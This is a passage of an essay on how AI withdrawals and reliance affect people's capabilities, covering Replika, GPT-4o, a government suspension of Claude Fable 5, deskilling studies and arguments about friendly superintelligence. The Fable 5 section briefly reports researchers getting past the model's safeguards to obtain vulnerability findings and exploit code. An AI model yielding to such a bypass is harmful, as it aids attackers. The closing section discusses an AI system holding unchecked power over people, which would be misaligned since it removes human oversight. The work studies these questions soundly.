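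On 3 February Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was concerned about children and emotionally vulnerable people, since the app did not check users' ages. The Conversation links the change to this order, under which the company risked a fine of $21.5 million. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, gave another reason, according to The Decoder. She said that with more powerful models the company could not see how to make conversations both unfiltered and "really safe for everyone". Users complained that the company had attracted them by advertising the feature it had now removed.

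The advertisements might have supported a claim under consumer law, but the natural remedy would have been a refund, not the return of Lily Rose. Italy's authority was protecting people's data and children's interests, so its order gave existing users no right to keep what they had. The company restored the feature because users protested. In late March, Kuyda let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

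De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the change to study users' attachment to their companions. Many users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual. Those who felt this more strongly mourned more and valued the "new" companion less relative to the original. Experiments supported the explanation that this perceived change in identity caused the reactions. In further studies, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of various other products.

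The people in these studies had chosen to use companion apps, so the results do not show how most people would react. People who say they feel closer to an app than to a friend also may not treat it that way over many years. But the finding about identity explains why a substitute may not help. Replika still offered Butterworth an avatar with the same name and pink hair, and he could have found erotic chat elsewhere. He had therefore lost fairly little if he wanted only conversation, but no other app could supply Lily Rose if he wanted her in particular.

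### GPT-4o

Many more people had the same problem in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Some users had come to rely on GPT-4o's warm manner for company, and they did not regard newer models as replacements, even though these were better at most tasks. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it.

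On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave final notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Such low use is a good reason for a company to stop maintaining a model. But under a threshold theory, each person's situation counts separately, and 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Subscribers could cancel, and at the time people with some technical skill could still reach versions of the model through OpenAI's programming interface, but neither option gave an ordinary user the same companion in the same place.

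Two weeks' notice may be plenty of time to move a spreadsheet to another program, but it is less clear how notice would help someone who is losing an AI companion. She can say goodbye and perhaps save the conversations, and she may be able to arrange other company. If she values that particular model, though, she will still have no substitute for it.

### Whether an AI companion provides affiliation

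It is doubtful that any of these users had lost affiliation in the sense Nussbaum's theory protects. Her list of capabilities includes both emotional attachment and affiliation. Emotional attachment, as she describes it, covers attachments to things as well as people and the ability to grieve for what one loses, so Butterworth's attachment to Lily Rose seems to qualify. Affiliation is more demanding, because it involves living with other people, showing concern for them, being able to imagine their situation, and having them treat one as an equal.

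Lily Rose could have recognised Butterworth as an equal only if something in the system was capable of recognising anybody, which is at best uncertain. She also had no say in the relationship. Kuyda's company decided that she would rebuff him, for reasons that had nothing to do with him. When a human partner rebuffs someone, the decision is the partner's own, and the person rebuffed can ask why, apologise or leave.

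Kuyda's company had kept romantic conversation in the app because users said it helped with loneliness and sadness. This relief is a real benefit, and it may be the only relief available to someone who is housebound. But Sen's objection to measuring contentment applies to treating users as the best judges of the app. A person who has given up on human company may be content with an app, and her contentment does not show that she could have had friends if she had wanted them.

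*The AI companion who cares*, a study of Replika's online forum, finds that features of the app's design encourage emotional bonds. It also describes ways those bonds break down. A company that profits from attachment has a reason to encourage it, whether or not it can promise to keep the companion running.

What a society owes these users depends partly on whether an AI companion provides affiliation. If it does, the supply should be secure, and two weeks' notice is much too short. If it doesn't, a lonely person with an AI companion was below the threshold for affiliation all along, and guaranteeing that the app would run forever would leave her there. She would need real opportunities for human company. The second view seems more plausible for the companions of 2023 to 2026. Even then, a supplier should not end the service carelessly, because the grief that De Freitas and colleagues measured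 is damage to emotional health, which is also on the list.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, an AI company, released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyberdefence. Three days later, the US government ordered it by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models, including Americans.

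The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, because several of the weaker models the company tested, which included some from competitors, identified the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it says researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

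Users lost a tool for coding, writing and research without notice, but most had good substitutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that the company's other models would stay available, and customers could also turn to competitors. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on anything that only it could do. Anthropic spoke of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure counts everyone with access and is weak evidence of how many needed it.

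Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government restored access in stages, first letting more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after about 18 days offline. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

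Fable 5 was slightly less useful for programmers after it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A record showing only that Fable 5 was available in early June and again in July would not show this change.

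Customers had no obvious way to contest the order. It was addressed to Anthropic, which complied but objected that the government should block a model only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would resemble what the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* won, except that the safeguards would belong to the supplier rather than its customers. The government could answer that notice and a hearing would have been dangerous here, because they would have given anyone who meant to misuse the model time to do it. This is a fair argument for a quick suspension, but a weaker one for giving no reasons or setting no deadline for review.

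Bove notes that the possibility of another order creates uncertainty for Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The company's relations with the government were already poor. The Department of Defense had designated it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's account does not link the June order to that dispute, but a user's access may still depend on her supplier's relations with the government, which she can neither see nor influence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

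### The cut-off that did not happen

OpenAI gave much more notice when it decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a widely used code editor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, finished buying Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract, and proposed to cut off access on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

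The 76 days between the announcement and the cut-off were the most notice that the contract provided for. The contract was between two companies, and the developers who used the editor were not parties to it. They still had a good fallback, because they could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

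On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The models would stay available, and developers would also get OpenAI's newest ones. The agreement includes stronger protections for how people use the models and their outputs, but neither company has said much about them, so outsiders cannot judge how likely another dispute is.

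The existing models worked throughout, so a series of snapshots would show no interruption. But for 96 days, from the announcement to the new agreement, developers did not know whether the arrangement would last. A team choosing its tools for the next year had to either make a switch it might not need or wait and risk a hurried one. This is a mild case of what Wolff and de-Shalit call planning blight. The announcement also had some immediate effect, even though the cut-off never came, because OpenAI had said it would supply no new models to the editor in the meantime.

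### What happens to people's work

The best-known evidence on how a withdrawal affects work comes from Italy in 2023. At the end of March, the same Italian authority that had acted against Replika ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. Programmers elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so economists could use them as a comparison group.

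Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries alike, such as a public holiday. The Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks also rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. At least part of the recovery may therefore have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT rather than learning to manage without it.

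A 50 per cent drop is surprisingly large given that ChatGPT was four months old and many programmers had not yet adopted it. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found more mixed results. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code in the short term after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. Neither paper's data identify who had been using ChatGPT, so the estimates average over everyone, including people who had not been using it. Given the larger study's results, it is unwise to rely on the 50 per cent figure.

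In 2023 programmers mostly copied short pieces of code from a chat window, whereas current systems can write and test whole programs. A similar ban today could do more harm because people delegate more work to AI, or less harm because they have more suppliers to turn to.

Short outages provide another test, since they come without warning and for reasons unrelated to what users are doing. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading volume in US shares fell while ChatGPT was down, and fell further for companies that had just released news. Investors were apparently using ChatGPT to interpret the news. The study shows that people relied on the tool, but a delayed trade is a small loss, and some investors probably lost nothing.

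None of these studies covers people who went years without a tool they had lost, or who could no longer do the work themselves because they had stopped practising. Experiments on users' own skills are better suited to studying that loss of skill.

### Short gaps with substitutes and losses without them

The five withdrawals differ most in how long they lasted and what people could use instead.

| Supply | Notice to users | Time without it | Closest substitute |
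|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and parts for Argus II | None, for at least one user | Since about 2020 | Other users' spare parts |
| Erotic role play in Replika | None | About seven weeks, for existing users | Other apps, with a different companion |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | None in 2025, about two weeks in 2026 | Days in 2025, permanent in 2026 | Newer models |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | About 18 days | Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model |
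| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days | None | Paying OpenAI directly |

To combine the length of a gap with a person's fallback, suppose that her fallback *f* stays constant for the *D* days until the supply returns. With a threshold of θ, her total shortfall is then

*S* = max(0, θ − *f*) × *D*.

If the threshold is 50, a programmer who can manage 70 with an older model has a shortfall of zero, and it would have stayed at zero even if Fable 5 had never come back. A patient whose level drops to 10 falls short by 40 a day, which adds up to 720 after 18 days and 438,000 after thirty years. The formula leaves out lasting damage, which even a short gap in the supply of heart tablets can cause.

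Argus II exposes a weakness in the security reading as defined so far. Suppose the implant raised someone's sight from 10 to 20. She was below the threshold of 50 before the surgery, while the device worked, and after it failed. Neither reading would register any change, since both depend only on whether she is above the threshold. Yet she lost half her sight when the device failed, and may also have lost the chance of an MRI scan. A theory that gives credit for progress below the threshold should also protect that progress. Security probably matters most there, because people who are below the threshold even with a supply usually have the least to fall back on.

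When a supply stops, people also cannot tell which kind of withdrawal they are facing. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, but nobody knew this would take 18 days. In 2020, Perk might reasonably have hoped that a buyer would rescue Second Sight and start making parts again. Someone deciding how far to rely on a supply can seldom predict how long a gap will last, but she can find out beforehand what she would do without it.

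She might also use two suppliers. If each has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 per cent. If one order could stop both, it may be close to 5 per cent. The summer of 2026 was closer to the second case than the number of competing models would suggest. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, while Fable 5 was unavailable, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Both companies still offered older models, which were enough for most purposes. Someone who needed the newest models could have had accounts with both companies and still been unable to use either model.

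## Colonoscopy, mathematics and programming: what remains when the AI is removed

A person who loses her usual AI has to fall back on older tools, other people and her own skills. Studies of bans and outages measure all three together, because they record what people produce with whatever help they can still get. To measure skill alone, researchers have to test people without AI after they have worked with it. They can then compare the results with the same people's earlier performance, or with that of people who never had the AI.

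People may do badly on a test without AI because they have lost a skill, or because they never learned it while the AI did the work they would have learned from. They may also still have the skill but not be using it, for instance because they no longer look as carefully. The score could be equally low in each case, but how well the person could manage without the AI would be quite different. A doctor who has only become less careful might recover within days of hearing that the AI is gone, while someone who never learned to read code would need months of teaching.

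### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The clinics belonged to a larger trial, so the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study's main comparison covered only colonoscopies without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the system arrived, and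 in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

A drop of this size is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but something other than AI could have caused it. In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who gets a treatment, so on average the groups differ in nothing else. The larger trial randomised whether a particular colonoscopy used AI, but all the doctors started working with AI at about the same time, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without it. Anything else that changed in those clinics that winter could therefore explain the drop.

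The clinics' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas for that reason alone. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, which hardly altered the result, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

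The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women among the doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent for the fourteen men, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start fell the most. A clinic that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, and treats it as an early signal.

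Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. A doctor's detection rate without AI is the rate she would reach if she looked as carefully as she could, multiplied by the fraction of that rate she reaches on an ordinary day. The Polish rate fell to 79 per cent of its earlier level. Either factor could have fallen by 21 per cent, or each could have fallen by less, and we cannot tell which from detection rates alone.

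Two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite make a change of habit plausible. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. But the Polish doctors presumably knew when the system was off, and they still found fewer adenomas. Researchers could test whether doctors had lost skill or only changed their habits by telling some of them, on days without AI, to search as if they had never had it. If their detection rate immediately returned to 28 per cent, that would show they had kept the skill.

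The system did not fully make up for the fall either. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on days with AI, compared with 22.4 per cent on days without it and 28.4 per cent before it was introduced, although the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent may be due to chance. A trial that compared only the days with and without AI would have shown a benefit of about three percentage points from the system, even if patients had been better off before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way.

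### Norwegian doctors who stopped using AI

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the study measured their unaided performance. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI is removed completely. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study counted polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 millimetres across, rather than adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm. The figures are the percentage of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one such polyp.

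| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept part of the gain after it was removed, but their patients in that last phase were older and more of them had symptoms. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, almost none of the gain remained. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Six of the thirteen doctors did worse after AI than before it, five did better and two stayed about the same.

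Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. However, the Norwegian results do not show a recovery, because the study never tested the doctors without AI during the months they were using it. They may have had no decline to recover from. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much.

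The study is also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. One of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase. Because these doctors went through the phases in the same order over roughly a year and a half, ordinary learning could have hidden some decline.

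### Mathematics in a Turkish high school

Students have less skill to lose than doctors, so the main danger for them is that they never develop it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

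One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* explains that GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

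| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor giving hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot used it as a "crutch", in Bastani and colleagues' word, and missed the practice that the students with textbooks were getting. They had not forgotten any mathematics. An assessor who looked only at practice grades would have thought both AI groups were ahead. In terms of the two loans to Vasanti, their capability *c* had risen while their fallback *f* had stayed level or dropped behind that of their classmates.

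GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm but had no lasting benefit. Tech & Learning's *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor* quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, who had expected students with the tutor to beat those without AI in the exam. The tutor group's practice grades more than doubled, but these students learned about as much as they would have from their notes.

This trial is stronger evidence than the Polish study because it assigned the tools at random. However, it covered only one school, a few weeks' worth of topics and a model from 2023. Newer systems may explain mathematics better, but they can also do more of a student's homework. The trial also doesn't show whether the students who fell behind would have caught up by the end of the year.

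### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, most of them professionals. The programmers had to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio. Half could use a chatbot, which would write the complete solution if asked. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

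According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The paper gives the gap both as 17 per cent and as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 per cent of the marks. On either figure, the AI group scored roughly a quarter lower, a bigger relative shortfall than the Turkish students had.

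The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. They were furthest behind on test questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and distinguished six ways of using the chatbot.

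| How they used the chatbot | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

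The two programmers in the last row took less than five minutes longer than those who had the chatbot write everything, and scored more than twice as high. But the programmers chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and two people are too few to prove much.

The main result also comes from a small sample and a quiz taken minutes after the tasks. Someone who scored badly might learn Trio well a month later, when her job requires it. Shen and Tamkin expect worse results with newer tools that write whole programs and leave the programmer with less to do, but their experiment did not test this.

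In early trial runs, about a third of the people in the group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after an explicit warning. The researchers had to recruit from another platform and check screen recordings.

### When the benefit lasts

Some later experiments had similar results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people who had AI help were less persistent and did worse on their own. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Since participants chose whether to ask, some of those who did may have been struggling anyway.

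Other results are more encouraging. In one experiment, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with ordinary AI tools. On a test without AI, those who had been allowed the tools did better by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. They were still ahead a week later, and the essays they wrote then without AI were also better in style and relevance. Students who had used AI to explain ideas kept more of the benefit than those who had used it to generate text, who wrote better essays at first but lost that advantage as soon as the AI was removed.

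So AI seems to leave people less able to manage alone mainly when it takes over the part of the work that teaches them something. The undergraduates spent less time drafting and could spend more on understanding the topic, while many of the Turkish students let the chatbot do the mathematics.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for the same difference outside the laboratory. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025. He also checked which of them entered two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. His results are consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding people who used it instead of practice. Talent may explain some of this, because the study did not assign anyone to either way of working. But Yao seems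 right to start from the premise that two programmers can produce identical work with AI and have very different skills.

An employer or a government would find that difference hard to see. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use show much more about how people apply existing skills than about whether they are forming new ones. It argues that nobody is well placed to notice if AI is eroding learning on a large scale, but does not claim that this is happening.

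Some people gain a new ability with AI and lose it when the AI is removed. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not without it. The study compared the AI to an exoskeleton. These consultants were no worse off afterwards than before they had the AI, unless they had meanwhile taken on a job or a mortgage that depended on the ability.

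### Calculators and autopilots

Losing a skill is not always a misfortune. Many people are probably worse at long division than their grandparents were, but few would say this puts them below any threshold of capability. Calculators are cheap, many firms make them, and their owners control them, so someone who cannot divide 9,216 by 48 in her head can still count on getting the answer. On this view, the loss of a skill threatens the security of a capability only if access to the tool that replaces the skill is uncertain.

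Colonoscopy can be used to put rough numbers on this. Suppose that doctors do become six percentage points worse without AI, and that the AI is unavailable for a share *u* of colonoscopies. In a thousand colonoscopies, the number of patients whose adenomas they miss as a result is

1,000 × *u* × 0.06.

If the system is down for one colonoscopy in a hundred, this comes to 0.6 patients. In the Polish clinics, where it was off for nearly half of colonoscopies, the same loss of skill would come to about 28 patients, almost fifty times as many.

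Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They prefer the term "skill reallocation". If AI reliably finds polyps, doctors will practise finding them less and can pay more attention to exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They compare AI to calculators and autopilots, and argue that this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

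But those two comparisons lead to different policies. Hardly anyone asks accountants to practise long division in case their calculators stop working. A pilot, however, may have to take over from the autopilot in mid-flight, so she needs to know how to fly manually. The published reply to van de Sande and colleagues cites research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. The letter's own recommendations fit the autopilot comparison better, since it recommends that hospitals schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off and monitor doctors' performance with and without it separately.

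Most chatbots also fall between the two. They are cheap and several firms offer them, but they run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change or withdraw them overnight, as users of Replika and GPT-4o found. A model that runs on a person's own laptop is more like a calculator. How much a fading skill matters therefore depends on the terms of supply as well as how good the AI is.

Even a perfectly secure supply of AI would not always be enough, because AI makes mistakes. Calculators are so rarely wrong that their owners don't need to be able to check them, but programmers still have to notice when an AI system's code is faulty. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had learned least about finding errors. Programmers therefore need their own skill to use AI well, not only to manage without it. This objection will weaken as AI becomes more reliable, although the remaining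 mistakes may be harder to spot.

People also need some skills to learn others. Schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators because the children will need a feel for numbers to learn algebra. The Turkish students were practising so that they would understand next year's mathematics, even though they could have looked up the answer to any problem in their exam.

### What nobody else can do for a person

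Another reply to the calculator argument is that people have to exercise some capabilities themselves to have them. If someone wants to know what 17 times 24 is, any method that gives 408 will do. Practical reason, which is on Nussbaum's list, is different. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to leave her husband, where to live and what work to look for, and does whatever it recommends. She may have an excellent plan for her life, but she has neither formed nor examined it herself, and making the system more reliable would not change that. Play is similar, since nobody can play on someone else's behalf.

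A defender of the calculator argument could compare the woman to the person who fasts in Sen's example, since she might be able to make her own decisions and prefer not to. But the comparison holds only while she could still make them herself. If she has lost the skill of deciding, or never formed it, she is more like the person who is starving, even if she is content.

So the reply rests partly on the empirical claim that people who stop making their own decisions eventually become unable to make them. None of these studies tested this claim. Someone can be bad at finding polyps, solving equations and using Trio and still run her life well. Liu and colleagues' result is probably the most relevant, because working out how to live takes some willingness to stay with a hard problem. Still, giving up sooner on an experimental task is far from being unable to plan a life.

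People have always taken advice from parents, priests and doctors, and we don't normally conclude that they lack practical reason. It probably matters more whether they keep weighing that advice, as some of the programmers did when they asked the chatbot to explain its code. An adult can hand over her tax return, her route to work and most of her shopping and still be in charge of her life. Children are more at risk, because they have to develop the ability to decide before they can choose whether to use it. That is a reason to limit how many decisions an AI system makes for a child, even if the child will never lose access to it.

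## A friendly superintelligence that provides everything

Suppose nobody ever loses access. An AI system far more capable than any person or government grows the food, makes the medicines, teaches the children and keeps the peace. It wishes people well and lets them run their own lives. Everyone is above the threshold for each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. Asha and Beth both get their heart tablets from the system, which has never missed a delivery.

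The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Many people who worry about such a system try to solve what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to ensure that it keeps caring about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a solution would not be enough. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

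### Sparrow's argument

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

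The argument rests on Pettit's theory, in which a person is free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over her choices. Most of the dispute is about the word "arbitrarily". Sparrow, following Pettit, defines power as arbitrary if its holders can use it as they please, without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. A friendly system *would* consider them, so it is not obvious that its power is arbitrary.

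Sparrow considers several versions of this objection. One is that the system would interfere only for people's own good. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that people are free under a power only if they can resist it. Another is that the system might ask people what they want and then carry it out, as an executive carries out a legislature's decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he says that power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to give reasons that its citizens accept, and if they are not convinced, they have to be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, and its friendliness seemed important because people would have no other protection.

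Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would dominate people even if its designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. In his view, people would be free only if the system could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also add a danger, since its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

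He adds that people could not look the system in the eye as equals. They would pander to it, as cats and dogs work to please their owners, and worrying about its reactions would make it harder for them to plan. This part of the argument is weaker, because Beth has no reason to flatter the system if she would get her tablets even if she insulted it every day. The remaining objection is that the system has power over her, and anyone who thinks that only the probability of interference matters will be as unmoved by that here as in the case of the devoted volunteers.

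Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. But he makes a large concession in allowing that in some circumstances we should agree to become AI's pets. A woman who would die at forty without the system's medicines may well think her life is worth some loss of freedom.

### The comparison with God

Luck uses an analogy with flying to explain why the best case matters so much. Most people will board a plane despite a small risk of a crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would refuse to board, whatever the odds. If Sparrow is right about friendly superintelligence, we could likewise reject the whole project of building superintelligence, whatever the odds, provided that the alternatives were no worse.

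Luck then puts God in place of the machine. He uses a minimal conception from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Each of Sparrow's reasons applies, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist, even a loving God who never intervenes. Many people hope the opposite, and Luck thinks they must reject one of the argument's premises. He notes that Pettit once suggested that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a republic without domination, though this may have been a figure of speech.

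The comparison is less awkward for someone who worries about how likely the provider is to go wrong. In Swinburne's account, God's goodness follows from God's nature and cannot lapse. Engineers would have to make a machine friendly, and they might make a mistake. Someone with this worry can therefore consistently welcome God and fear the machine. Sparrow cannot give this answer, because he meant his argument to hold however reliably friendly the machine was.

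Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines that humanity grows decadent in the luxury a superintelligence provides and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. All other sentient life ends up dead or enslaved unless the system can act against human interests, in which case it steps in. Luck thinks a system that can do this is plainly better, even though it dominates us. He concludes that we should want "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as we can have while something can still stop us when stopping us is right.

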